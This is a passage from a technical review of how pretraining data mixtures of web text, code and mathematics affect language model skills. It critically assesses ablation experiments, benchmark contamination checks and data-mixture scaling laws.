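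Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues instead compared documents and test items by meaning. They used a language model to turn each one into a vector, and removed documents whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of any question or answer. This can catch a paraphrase, but it may miss a single test question in a long forum page because the vector describes the whole page. They removed less than 0.002% of documents, though most of their pages came from corpora that other teams had already checked.

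Retraining gives stronger evidence than counting matches. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) tested whether a new web filter owed its gains to leaked questions by removing every document that shared a 13-word sequence with any of 12 benchmarks, 0.13% of the total. It then filtered the rest again and trained new models from scratch. The filter still beat random selection, which rules out copied questions as the cause, but not reworded ones.

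### More mathematics, cleaner text or a familiar format

Zhou and colleagues ran experiments that help separate the effect of training on mathematical pages from the effect of extracting their equations better. They continued training TinyLlama, a model with about one billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical pages from one crawl. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, rose from 11.2 to 22.0 when they extracted the text with ordinary Trafilatura, which discards MathML equations, and to 23.8 when they first converted the equations to LaTeX. Training on mathematical pages therefore accounts for about 11 points of the gain and better extraction for about 2. The true effect of extraction is probably larger, because the ordinary version still contained every equation that somebody had typed as plain text or LaTeX.

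Extraction matters most when a test depends on content that the extractor damages. Li, Gardner and colleagues showed this with training text that was one-fifth pages containing data tables. On questions about tables, the model scored 11.9% when the text was extracted with Resiliparse, 3.7% with Trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText, which usually deletes tables.

Adding more mathematics of the same kind can help surprisingly little. During SmolLM2's main training run, OpenWebMath made up 5% of the mixture for two trillion tokens, or about 100 billion tokens of mathematics, but the model's GSM8K score rose only from 4.3% to 4.6%.

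Data format had a much larger effect in MegaMath's experiments. Zhou and colleagues used language models with 70 billion parameters or more to extract questions and answers from web pages and fill in missing steps. They then compared training for five billion tokens on each of three datasets: these pairs, FineMath4+, and WebInstruct, an existing set of question-answer pairs. The core benchmarks are the five used above. The other five are less directly mathematical or give less stable scores.

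| Training text | Core benchmarks | Other five |
|---|---|---|
| FineMath4+ | 28.3 | 19.6 |
| WebInstruct | 34.6 | 17.6 |
| Extracted pairs, basic prompt | 39.2 | 19.5 |
| Extracted pairs, prompt for simple explanations | 41.3 | 19.2 |
| Extracted pairs, prompt for simple and complete explanations | 48.8 | 23.6 |

The first three sets of question-answer pairs raised the core score by 6 to 13 points over FineMath4+ without improving the other five benchmarks. A general improvement in mathematics should have raised those scores too, so the models seem to have mostly learned to answer in the form that GSM8K and MATH require. Only the last version improved both the core score and the other benchmarks, which suggests that complete explanations taught something more. But the steps in those explanations came from models far stronger than the one in training, so the gain can't be credited to the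 web pages alone.

The level of the problems matters as well as their format. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports results from fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. Two sets of mostly competition-style problems raised scores on olympiad questions by 0.8 and 9.5 points. Scores on graduate and research-level questions fell by 0.5 points with the first set and did not change with the second.

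Newer corpora increasingly rely on rewritten text. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Science and Technology Towards AGI Part I*, released mathematical text in three grades: 170 billion tokens that had passed simple rules, 33 billion that a classifier had selected, and 88 billion that language models had rewritten or generated. The rewritten text includes graded exercises, textbook sections and conversations between teachers and students. Performance improved with each grade, and the top one also helped with programming and general language tasks. But rewriting changes format, clarity and content at once, which makes it harder to tell which change caused the improvement.

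*Limite 1B* (2026) describes a model built for mathematics and trained on 46% questions and answers, 19% synthetic teaching material and 35% filtered web pages. Language models rewrote about 40% of the web portion, so only about 21% of the mixture is original web text. A high score from a model like this is therefore poor evidence of how much mathematics a model can learn from the web as people wrote it.

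## Which skills gain and lose from code and mathematics data

A developer with a good code or mathematics corpus still has to decide what other data, if any, it will replace. Researchers have used two designs to study how code affects skills other than programming. The first fixes the training budget, so each token of code replaces a token of something else. If trivia scores fall, code may have damaged factual recall, or the model may simply have trained on fewer encyclopedia articles. The second keeps all the text and adds code to it, which increases the training budget. If reasoning scores rise, the cause may be the code or the longer training.

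### Replacing text with code and adding code to text

Petty and colleagues ran both designs on models with 374 million parameters, using C4 for text and public GitHub repositories for code. Every fixed-budget model trained on 132 billion tokens, of which code made up between 0% and 90%. Every additive model trained on 132 billion tokens of C4 and up to the same amount of code. The team also trained controls on C4 alone that matched the larger totals. With equal parts of text and code, the designs compare like this:

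| Model | C4 tokens | Code tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 132 billion | 0 | 132 billion |
| Fixed budget, half code | 66 billion | 66 billion | 132 billion |
| Additive, half code | 132 billion | 132 billion | 264 billion |
| Text only, longer training | 264 billion | 0 | 264 billion |

The additive model was trained on code and also received twice as much training as the first text-only model, so either difference could explain a gain. The longer text-only run shows what the extra training achieves without code. The team trained each mixture from five random seeds, which makes small differences more believable than in most work on this subject.

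Code helped on tasks with a formal output. One of them, COGS-vf, asks the model to translate a sentence such as "A dog chased the ball" into a notation like `chase(agent = dog, theme = ball)`. After some fine-tuning, the models are tested on familiar words and constructions in new combinations. On the harder half of this test, a linear fit to the results shows a gain of 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code in the fixed-budget design, and 16.5 points in the additive one. At a more ordinary code share of 25%, the fitted gain is only about four points. The models became better at putting the right word in the right role, while the share of outputs with balanced brackets barely changed.

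Arithmetic also improved, and the gain grew with the number of digits. In the fixed-budget runs, accuracy peaked between 40% and 50% code and then tended to fall. The questions were multiple choice, and the options for one multiplication included "banana" and "house", so a model could improve by learning what a plausible answer looks like without getting much better at multiplying.

The losses were in language and knowledge. Models trained on more code did worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the shared meaning in a group of related words, working out what an indirect reply implies and answering general knowledge questions. These scores fell in both designs. In the additive design, the models were trained on as much C4 as the text-only model, so missing text can't be the whole reason. Petty and colleagues suspect that a smaller share of natural language weakens what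 a model learns about linguistic structure. Another possibility is that a network of 374 million parameters has little capacity for both code and natural language, in which case larger models should lose less.

In the fixed-budget runs, the effect of code varied more across BIG-Bench's multiple-choice tasks than chance would explain (p = 0.0002), and the largest gains were also larger than chance would explain (p = 0.006). The average change was not significant. Petty and colleagues conclude that code helps on balance, which is a little stronger than this test supports.

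Larger models can also lose general skills even when nothing is removed from their training data. *PRISM* (2026) trained Granite-4 Micro, a finished base model with three billion parameters, on another 10.5 billion tokens of mathematics and code. The model's average in mathematics rose from 26.3 to 40.2 and its average in code from 1.3 to 9.6, but two averages of general benchmarks fell, from 66.0 to 63.5 and from 21.8 to 19.5. These losses are small compared with the gain in mathematics. Tripling the extra tokens added about two more points in mathematics, while the code average fell back to 7.6.

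### Early evidence that code helps reasoning

The idea that code improves models' general reasoning is older than these experiments. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, tested it by training a 2.6-billion-parameter model on 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with two existing PanGu models trained only on text.

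| Test | Text only, 2.6B | Text only, 13B | Text and code, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Legal questions (JEC-QA) | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science questions (ScienceQA) | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies (E-KAR) | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Questions about code (CosQA) | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code (MBPP) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 |

The model with code beat the text-only model of the same size on every test, and it beat a text-only model five times as large on all but one. This was striking in 2023, but the individual differences are slight. The logic scores correspond to 8, 10 and 9 correct answers out of 22, so adding code gained one correct answer. The advantage on ScienceQA was about a tenth of a point. The MBPP figures measure how closely a program's text matches a reference solution, not whether the program runs.

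The comparison also doesn't control for the amount of training. Petty and colleagues point out that the model with code trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only model of the same size on about 26.5 billion, and that the two differed in attention heads and optimiser settings. The models also used different tokenizers. The extra training alone could easily produce gains of this size.

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 470 million parameters on the same number of tokens, 200 billion each, with code shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. The text came from SlimPajama, a mixture of web pages, books, academic papers and Wikipedia, from which they had removed GitHub and StackExchange. They averaged the scores on 11 tests of natural-language reasoning and, separately, on two tests of factual knowledge.

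Reasoning scores were highest with 25% code, 3.4% above the model without code. They held up until code reached 75%, but a model trained only on code did 18.3% worse. Knowledge scores fell by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%. Programming scores rose roughly in proportion to the share of code. The model without code scored zero on average, as did the C4 models.

All these figures are relative changes, so a gain of 3.4% would take a score of 50 to 51.7. With only one model at each share, run-to-run variation could account for much of that gain. The best share tested was 25%, but the nearest others were 0% and 50%, so the true optimum could be 10% or 40%. The loss of knowledge at high shares is much too large to be noise, and it agrees with what Petty and colleagues found.

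Aryabumi and colleagues are better known for larger gains over a text-only model, including 8.2% in reasoning and twelvefold in code. Those came from a different recipe, in which a model trained first on equal parts text and code and then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. The twelvefold gain is not very informative because the text-only model scored close to zero on code. The reasoning gain is more interesting because the same recipe also raised knowledge scores by about 4%. A model can apparently spend a good part of its training on code without losing knowledge if it then trains mostly on text. At 2.8 billion parameters, models that finished on text still beat one trained on an even mixture by 6% to 7% on natural-language tasks, but they were more than 40% worse at code.

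An average over 11 reasoning tests may also hide gains on some tests and losses on others. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference sources. At 240 million parameters, a mixture that improved scores on one benchmark often lowered them on another in the same category. At one billion parameters, scores on related benchmarks tended to rise and fall together. A small average gain in "reasoning" at 470 million parameters is therefore weak evidence that code improves a general reasoning skill.

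### A regression over 92 public models

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, avoided most of the cost of training by studying 92 base models that other teams had released between 2019 and 2024, ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's size, architecture, number of training tokens and data composition, and fitted a regression based on decision trees to predict its benchmark scores.

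Including the architecture and data features reduced the average prediction error on HumanEval from 8.1 to 6.9 percentage points and on GSM8K from 6.0 to 5.1, though model size and token count still accounted for most of the predictive accuracy. The team then calculated Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features that produced it. Code shares above about 20% to 25% raised the predicted HumanEval score and lowered the predicted scores on language benchmarks such as LAMBADA and HellaSwag. The team concluded that 15% to 25% code is a reasonable balance.

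Aryabumi and colleagues found 25% to be the best of six shares for natural-language reasoning alone. Liu and colleagues present their range of 15% to 25% as a refinement of that number, but the range is a compromise between language and programming. For language inference alone, they put the best share at about 8%. Neither the 25% figure nor the range applies to a developer who cares only about programming or only about trivia.

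The regression shows only association because developers didn't assign code shares at random. A team that trains on 40% code usually wants a programming model, and it is likely to choose its web text, tokenizer and training length accordingly. Code shares have also changed over time, along with other parts of training. Llama 3 had 17% code, up from 4.5% in Llama 2, but it also had far more training data. The regression includes the number of tokens, but it can't include every improvement in filtering from the same period. With 92 models and dozens of features, it is hard to find two models that differ only in their share of code. Developers are also more likely to release models that turned out well. Because many don't publish their full corpus, Liu's team partly inferred data composition from text the models generated.

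To check the pattern, the team trained models with 460 million parameters on several mixtures for 10 billion tokens each and measured their loss on the benchmarks. The results largely matched the regression's predictions. This is causal evidence, but the runs covered only the first tenth of a learning-rate schedule designed for 100 billion tokens, when a model has learned little of what it could from any source.

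### Removing standalone code or mathematics

*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, by Zhao, Fang and colleagues, is the most detailed challenge to the belief that code helps reasoning. They divided a corpus of 10 trillion tokens into seven domains: web pages, code, mathematics, Wikipedia, books, multilingual text and Code-NL. Their code domain is unusually strict, containing standalone programs, mostly from GitHub, with comments and explanations removed. Code-NL holds text that alternates between code and natural language, such as notebooks, question-and-answer pages and worked numerical problems.

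The team trained one model on the full corpus, one without the code domain and one without mathematics. They kept the number of training tokens the same by expanding the other domains in proportion to replace the removed data. Code-NL remained in all three training sets.

Their models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Judging from the published dimensions, a version with 16 experts per layer has very roughly five billion parameters and uses a little over one billion of them for each token. Training ran for 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences each. If a sequence had 4,096 tokens, a common length, each run covered about 200 billion tokens. The 10 trillion figure is therefore the size of the pool from which the team drew its data, and each model trained on only a small part of it.

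Adding standalone code under this fixed budget was associated with a 14.38% lower average on mathematics benchmarks. The loss was concentrated on the difficult ones. Scores fell by 22.64% on MATH and 47.16% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, but rose by 0.4% on GSM8K. Scores on PIQA and HellaSwag fell by a little over 2%. Adding mathematics raised competitive programming scores by 37.11% on CodeForces and 11.26% on LiveCodeBench. It also led to a 17.30% lower score on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a given program does.

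These are again relative changes, and some start from very low scores. Zhao and colleagues also give absolute scores for four further models, two mixtures of experts and two dense networks. The table shows the scores for three of them, in per cent.

| Model and corpus | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | HumanEval | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **32 experts**, full corpus | 54.6 | 26.4 | 10.2 | 47.0 | 41.0 |
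| without standalone code | 56.5 | 33.6 | 9.3 | 17.7 | 48.8 |
| without mathematics | 25.3 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 38.4 | 43.7 |
| **Dense, 5 billion**, full corpus | 64.6 | 38.0 | 15.6 | 48.8 | 58.3 |
| without standalone code | 63.1 | 45.4 | 12.9 | 25.0 | 61.0 |
| without mathematics | 44.3 | 11.6 | 2.7 | 49.4 | 60.0 |
| **Dense, 1 billion**, full corpus | 27.0 | 22.8 | 4.2 | 24.4 | 28.5 |
| without standalone code | 29.6 | 25.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 36.3 |
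| without mathematics | 11.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 9.2 | 34.2 |

The largest effects by far come from removing standalone code, which lowers HumanEval by 22 to 29 points, and removing mathematics, which lowers MATH by about 20 to 26. The effects of one domain on the other are modest by comparison, but adding code lowers MATH by 3 to 7 points and ARC Challenge by 2 to 8 in all four models, including the one with 16 experts.

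Several of the main results don't hold in these four models, although the paper describes the models' results as consistent with the main experiment. OlympiadBench scores are higher with standalone code in all four, whereas the main text reports a loss of 47%. The claim that mathematics harms code reasoning looks especially weak. CruxEval scores are higher with mathematics in all four, whereas the main text reports a loss of 17%. With mathematics, CodeForces rises from 3.9% to 5.6% in the 32-expert model, doesn't change in two of the others and falls from 5.9% to 1.2% in the five-billion-parameter model. With scores this low, a few problems can reverse the result. The full table also contains some errors, such as a PIQA score of 20% on a test where guessing gives 50%, so small differences in it aren't very reliable.

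Even the lower MATH score with code in the mixture doesn't show that code interferes with mathematical thinking, because removing code increased the share of every other domain, including mathematics. If a corpus was 20% code and 10% mathematics, removing the code would raise the share of mathematics to 12.5%, and the model would train on a quarter more of it. That increase would be expected to improve the MATH score even if code had no effect on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues recognise this budget effect in an appendix. They could have separated it from interference by replacing the code with web pages alone, which would have kept the amount of mathematics constant.

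The C4 models stayed at chance on GSM8K and HumanEval even at seven billion parameters, but the dense five-billion-parameter model solved 44% of GSM8K when trained without the mathematics domain and 25% of HumanEval when trained without standalone code. It therefore learned a good deal of both skills from other parts of the corpus. Code-NL is the most likely source because it contains programs and worked calculations together with explanations, though the web pages and books may also have contributed.

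### Text that mixes code or mathematics with explanation

Zhao and colleagues think earlier researchers credited code with gains that came from mixed text. The code data in the older experiments often included notebooks, forum threads and commented files, which connect formal steps to plain language. On this view, a model learns to reason from seeing the steps and their explanation together, and training on executable programs alone does little for skills outside programming.

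The idea is plausible, but the ablations don't test it directly. Every run included Code-NL, so the ablations measure only what standalone programs add when a model also trains on mixed text. They don't show what mixed text adds or what removing both would do. If either source can teach step-by-step procedure, removing standalone code might do no harm because Code-NL still teaches it. Removing both could then cause a large loss in mathematics, and the older claim would be partly right.

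Aryabumi and colleagues provide some indirect support for Zhao's explanation. They replaced part of the code in a code-only training mixture with other material, keeping the total at 200 billion tokens.

| Replacement | Share of tokens | Natural-language reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markup such as HTML and Markdown | 20% | 2.8% higher | 15.7% lower |
| GitHub issues, StackExchange and notebooks | 15% | 6.3% higher | 9.4% lower |
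| Synthetic, verified Python problems | 10% | 9.0% higher | 44.9% higher |

The code-adjacent text in the second row is close to what Zhao's team calls Code-NL, and it improved reasoning. But these models were trained on almost no ordinary prose, so any extra English may have helped, whether or not it explained code. The synthetic problems helped most despite having the smallest share, which suggests that quality matters at least as much as the proportion of English.

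Zhao and colleagues also tried to select the useful kind of text within mathematics. They trained a fastText classifier to distinguish 200,000 code samples from ordinary web text, then used it to find mathematical documents laid out like code, which they call cognitive scaffolds. A typical example sets out its subgoals, works through numbered steps and checks the result. They replaced part of the mathematics domain with these documents, keeping its total size the same.

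The average mathematics score rose by 17.56%, with gains of 23.17% on MATH and 47.78% on OlympiadBench, but GSM8K fell by 6.29%. Programming scores dropped by only about 1%. Because the mathematics budget was fixed, the choice of documents must account for the gain. Besides differing in structure, the selected documents were more than five times as long as the ordinary mathematical text (2,821 against 531) and had more steps in each derivation (4.4 against 3.4). Longer and more complete solutions also helped in the MegaMath experiments, which used no classifier trained on code. The result is therefore stronger evidence that thorough worked solutions help than that resemblance to code does.

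In other recent experiments, worked reasoning was also more useful than general mathematical prose. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text, replacing different shares of FineMath with problems and worked solutions. The loss fell to 1.613 at a 10% share and reached its minimum of 1.608 at 20%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first 10%. The solutions amounted to only 277 million tokens, so the model with the 20% share was trained on them about seven times.

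*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar effect in pretraining runs of one trillion tokens. Adding a large, varied set of reasoning examples helped most, raising mathematics scores by 28.4% and code scores by 9% over the baseline. A smaller, higher-quality set helped only modestly. Such sets cover several subjects, so the gain in code may come from their programming examples rather than from transfer from mathematics. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that mathematics and code generally compete. The outcome seems to depend on which documents represent each domain.

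### Disagreements about definitions and about results

The word "code" covers quite different things in these experiments, and so does the text that it replaces.

| Experiment | What counts as code | What the model without code still reads |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Python files | Chinese text from several sources |
| Petty and colleagues | GitHub files, including comments | C4 |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | Programs and, in some runs, markup and code-adjacent text | SlimPajama without GitHub or StackExchange |
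| Liu and colleagues | Whatever developers describe as code | Varies by model |
| Zhao and colleagues | Standalone programs without comments | Six other domains, including Code-NL and mathematics |

Differences in training data and tests explain part of the disagreement between Aryabumi's team and Zhao's. Aryabumi's model without code also lacked the StackExchange threads that combine code with explanation, so adding code gave it kinds of text that Zhao's model without code already had. Aryabumi's 11 reasoning benchmarks cover skills such as inference between sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to, while Zhao's largest reported losses are in competition mathematics. Code could help slightly with the skills Aryabumi tested and displace useful training for competition mathematics.

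Ma, Yu and colleagues added plain Python files, so definitions don't explain their positive result. The longer training and different model settings are likelier reasons. Definitions also don't explain the gain in arithmetic that Petty and colleagues observed, which may depend more on what the code replaced. C4 contains little mathematics, so replacing C4 text with code removes almost no mathematical text, whereas the same exchange in Zhao's corpus did displace some.

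A small experiment in *MathaMAGICal* (November 2026) supports the view that code can prepare a model for arithmetic. Two models with 86 million parameters trained first on either code or web text, then on the same 800 steps of mathematics. The model that started with code went on to answer 130 of 200 new arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 26 for the model that started with web text. The skill was limited to numbers in the range the models had trained on, and the result may not hold for larger models. But because both models had the same mathematics phase, the difference can't come from other data displacing mathematics, as it can in Zhao's experiment.

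It remains unclear whether standalone code improves harder mathematics when the amount of mathematical text is held constant. The evidence on everyday reasoning also conflicts. Aryabumi's team found a gain of 3.4% when code made up a quarter of the data, while Zhao's team found losses of about 2% on HellaSwag and PIQA. Both teams relied on single runs, which can't establish even the direction of differences this small. In most fixed-budget experiments, code reduces factual knowledge, and the loss grows steeply when code makes up most of the corpus.

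A decisive experiment would remove standalone code, mixed text or both, replace what was removed with general web pages only, and keep the share of mathematics fixed. It would train each version with several random seeds. If mathematics scores fell only when mixed text was removed, Zhao's explanation would be right. If they fell only when both were removed, the two kinds of text would be substitutes, and a developer could choose between them based on how much programming the model needs to do.

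## Scaling laws that include the data mixture

The standard scaling law counts training tokens and ignores their content. Several teams have since added the data mixture, so that one formula can cover models trained on different blends of web text, code and mathematics. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, start from a version in which every constant can depend on the mixture:

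$$L = E(h) + A(h)\,N^{-\alpha(h)} + B(h)\,D^{-\beta(h)}$$

*L* is the loss on the text that matters to the developer, such as code, and *h* is the list of shares, with $h_i$ for source *i*. A constant written as $E(h)$ depends on those shares. Each team lets the mixture change some constants and holds the rest fixed. This choice often makes little difference within the range of an experiment, but it leads to very different forecasts for large runs.

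### Floor, coefficient and exponent

A mixture can change the floor *E*, the loss that would remain after unlimited training. This happens if predicting the test text requires something a model cannot learn from the mixture.

It can also change the coefficient *B*. Suppose a model learns to predict code only from code, which makes up a share *h* of its training tokens. The data penalty on code is then

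$$\frac{B}{(hD)^{\beta}} = \frac{B\,h^{-\beta}}{D^{\beta}}$$

The exponent stays the same and the coefficient grows as *h* shrinks. A corpus with 1% code needs ten times as many tokens as one with 10% code to reach the same loss.

Or the mixture can change the exponent β, so that each doubling of the training tokens removes a smaller fraction of the penalty.

An invented example shows how much these possibilities differ. Two very large models each train on 10 billion tokens, one from a corpus with code and one from a corpus without it, and the model without code has a loss on code that is 0.20 higher. For the corpus with code, the data penalty at 10 billion tokens is 0.40 and the exponent is 0.30. The table shows how the gap changes as training data increases if the corpus without code has a higher floor, a coefficient 1.5 times as large, or an exponent of 0.15 (with the coefficient set so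 that the gap still starts at 0.20).

| Training tokens | Gap with a higher floor | Gap with a larger coefficient | Gap with a smaller exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 billion | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1 trillion | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 10 trillion | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

With the larger coefficient, the model without code always needs about 3.9 times as many tokens to match the model with code. With the smaller exponent, it needs 15 times as many to match a 10-billion-token run and 150 times as many to match a 100-billion-token run. With the higher floor, it can never match a run much longer than 100 billion tokens.

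The gaps for the floor and the exponent are almost the same over a thousandfold range of tokens, so only a very precise experiment could tell them apart.

Large floor effects are doubtful when the corpus contains at least some code. If a share *h* of the documents is code, an ideal model of the mixture gives any code file at least *h* times the probability that an ideal model of code alone would give it. Its total loss on the file is therefore higher by at most −ln *h*. With 1% code, the increase is at most 4.6 nats, or about 0.005 per token in a file of 1,000 tokens. This limit doesn't apply to a corpus with no code. If two corpora that both contain code seem to have very different floors, the apparent gap is probably due to slow learning.

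### Laws with the same exponents for every mixture

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, held model size and training tokens fixed and modelled the loss on text of type *i* as

$$L_i = c_i + b_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\,h_j\Big)$$

The constant $c_i$ is the floor of the predicted loss, $b_i$ sets the size of the excess above it, and $t_{ij}$ measures how source *j* affects the loss on text *i*. A negative $t_{ij}$ means the source helps. In an invented example that mixes code and web text, $c$ and $b$ for code are both 0.8, and $t$ is −10 for the code source and 0 for the web source. The predicted loss on code is 1.60 with no code in the mixture, 1.29 with 5%, 1.09 with 10% and 0.91 with 20%. Each added percentage point of code removes a little under 10% of the remaining excess. Because the shares sum to 1, only the differences between the $t$ values matter.

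The exponential law fits well at a single scale. *Aioli* (2024) reports an average R² of 0.991 after refitting it in six settings. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) gave it a harder test, using 64 one-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different random mixture of 17 sources. On mixtures held out of the fit, the exponential law had an average relative error of 7.0%, against 2.2% for a law from Shukor's team. Their average absolute errors were much closer, at 0.059 and 0.052. The exponential law's larger errors must therefore fall mostly on text with low loss, where even a small absolute error is a large percentage.

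The formula doesn't include model size or training tokens, so Ye's team combined it with separate power laws for training steps and model size to reach larger scales, as *Chameleon* (2025) describes. The procedure used four sizes of small model and 20 mixtures. *Chameleon* also reports testing the mixture Ye's team recommended on a 684-million-parameter model. Compared with *Chameleon*'s own mixture, Ye's gave lower perplexity on GitHub code (4.01 against 4.20) and academic papers, but higher perplexity on books and web text. Ye's team had chosen their mixture for a different corpus, which put it at a slight disadvantage in this test.

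Shukor and colleagues put mixture, model size and tokens into one formula. Their additive law is

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The second term is a floor that falls as useful sources get larger shares. Nothing else depends on the mixture, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. Their joint law keeps this floor and also lets the mixture change the two coefficients:

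$$A(h) = \Big(\sum_i C_{A,i}\,h_i\Big)^{\gamma_A} \qquad B(h) = \Big(\sum_i C_{B,i}\,h_i\Big)^{\gamma_B}$$

Under the joint law, the best mixture can change as models grow. With seven sources, the additive law has 19 constants for each type of test text, and the joint law has 33.

The team fitted both laws to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on up to 46 billion tokens from the seven sources of SlimPajama. They then used them to predict the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 150 billion tokens. The table gives the average relative errors of these predictions.

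| Test text | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| StackExchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Common Crawl | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| GitHub code | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| Academic papers | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |
| Average | 1.39% | 1.30% |

The joint law always fits the small runs at least as well as the additive law, because it includes the additive law as a special case. On the larger runs, it did better only for academic papers and Wikipedia, and its error on code was twice the additive law's. When the team checked four sources with a more realistic learning-rate schedule, the error was 0.76% for the additive law and 0.54% for the joint law.

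Shukor and colleagues also tried letting the mixture change the exponents and concluded that this brought no significant improvement. For language models, the version with variable exponents had the lowest average error of all, 1.21%, but the difference was small. On models trained on both text and images, it did slightly worse than the joint law. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the exponents depend on the mixture.

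The mixtures used limit what these experiments can show about C4. Every source in the fitting runs supplied at least about a tenth of the tokens, so with seven sources, code made up roughly 10% to 40%. If exponents change mainly when a source is missing, these runs couldn't reveal that change.

The predicted mixtures did produce better models. The team trained four models with seven billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each. The model whose mixture was chosen to lower the loss on OpenHermes, the instruction dataset that DCLM's classifier also used, scored 58 on CORE and 37% on MMLU. The model trained on SlimPajama's ordinary proportions scored 52 on CORE and 25% on MMLU, which is no better than random guessing. None of the reported tests involved writing programs or solving mathematics problems.

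### An exponent that depends on the mixture

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, let each source change the data exponent, by a different amount for each benchmark. Their derivation starts by splitting the total number of tokens among the sources:

$$\ln D = \sum_k h_k \ln(h_k D) + S, \qquad S = -\sum_k h_k \ln h_k$$

This is true for any mixture. Each $\ln(h_k D)$ is $\ln h_k + \ln D$, so the sum comes to $\ln D - S$. Substituting the identity into the ordinary data term gives

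$$\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = \exp\Big(\ln B - \sum_k \beta\,h_k \ln(h_k D) - \beta S\Big)$$

So far nothing has changed except the notation. The new step is to replace β inside the sum with $\beta + \gamma_k$, where $\gamma_k$ is positive if source *k* helps on the benchmark and negative if it interferes. The β terms still add up to $\beta \ln D$, which leaves

$$\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \prod_k (h_k D)^{-\gamma_k h_k}$$

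Collecting the powers of *D* shows what the law assumes. The data exponent for a whole mixture is

$$\beta + \sum_k h_k \gamma_k$$

which is the baseline plus an average of the adjustments, weighted by share. For HumanEval, the fitted adjustments are +1.34 for mathematics, +0.47 for code and −0.45 for web text. Moving 10% of the tokens from web text to code therefore raises the exponent by about 0.09, and moving them to mathematics raises it by about 0.18. These numbers are on a transformed scale, because the team converted each benchmark's results to ranks and then to a bell curve before fitting. They show direction and relative strength better than actual rates.

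The data came from 52 public models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, evaluated on 11 benchmarks. Thirty belong to DataDecide, a set trained on variants of the Dolma corpus, some with particular sources removed. More than half of the 52 models scored exactly zero on HumanEval, so for tests with written answers Hamidieh and colleagues measured bits per byte on the correct answers instead. A law based only on model size and training tokens still explained little of the variation on code, with an R² on held-out models of 0.41 on HumanEval and 0.20 on MBPP. Adding the data mixture raised these to 0.92 and 0.88.

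They also fitted a separate curve to the models trained on each Dolma variant. On HumanEval, the data exponent was 0.45 with the full mixture and 0.18 with code removed. The number of tokens needed to halve the data penalty is multiplied by $2^{1/\beta}$:

| Corpus | Data exponent | Tokens to halve the penalty | Tokens to quarter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.45 | 4.7 times as many | 22 times as many |
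| Code removed | 0.18 | 47 times as many | about 2,200 times as many |

If these exponents held at larger scales, a model trained without code would keep getting better at predicting programs, but so slowly that extra training would hardly be worthwhile. That would be consistent with the C4 models scoring at chance on code. The forecast is very sensitive to the exponent. Halving the penalty would take 16 times as many tokens with an exponent of 0.25, and about 100 times as many with an exponent of 0.15.

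### Tests of the fitted exponents

The exponent for each mixture is estimated from very few models. Hamidieh and colleagues don't state how many they used for each one, but the 30 DataDecide models cover the full Dolma mixture and four versions with something removed, which gives six models per mixture if they are evenly divided. The fit with a separate exponent for each mixture has an R² of 1.00, but this means little when each curve is fitted to so few points.

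The effects of more tokens and larger models are also hard to separate, since larger models usually train on more text. Among the 52 models, the best-fitting data exponent could vary tenfold with almost no change in R². The team notes that the adjustments for each source are much more stable than the exponents, but the 0.45 and 0.18 are exponents. The paper also reports that the gap between corpora with and without code "holds as models grow". In the invented example above, a gap like that is as consistent with a higher floor as with a smaller exponent.

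The high R² on held-out models is less impressive than it looks, because the test mainly checks predictions for new model sizes on familiar mixtures. The 52 models represent perhaps ten mixtures, and 13 of them trained on The Pile alone. When the team held out a fifth of the models, others with the same mixture usually remained in the fit. The adjustments can also reflect other differences between model families, such as architecture or the quality of their web text. The regression over 92 public models had the same weakness.

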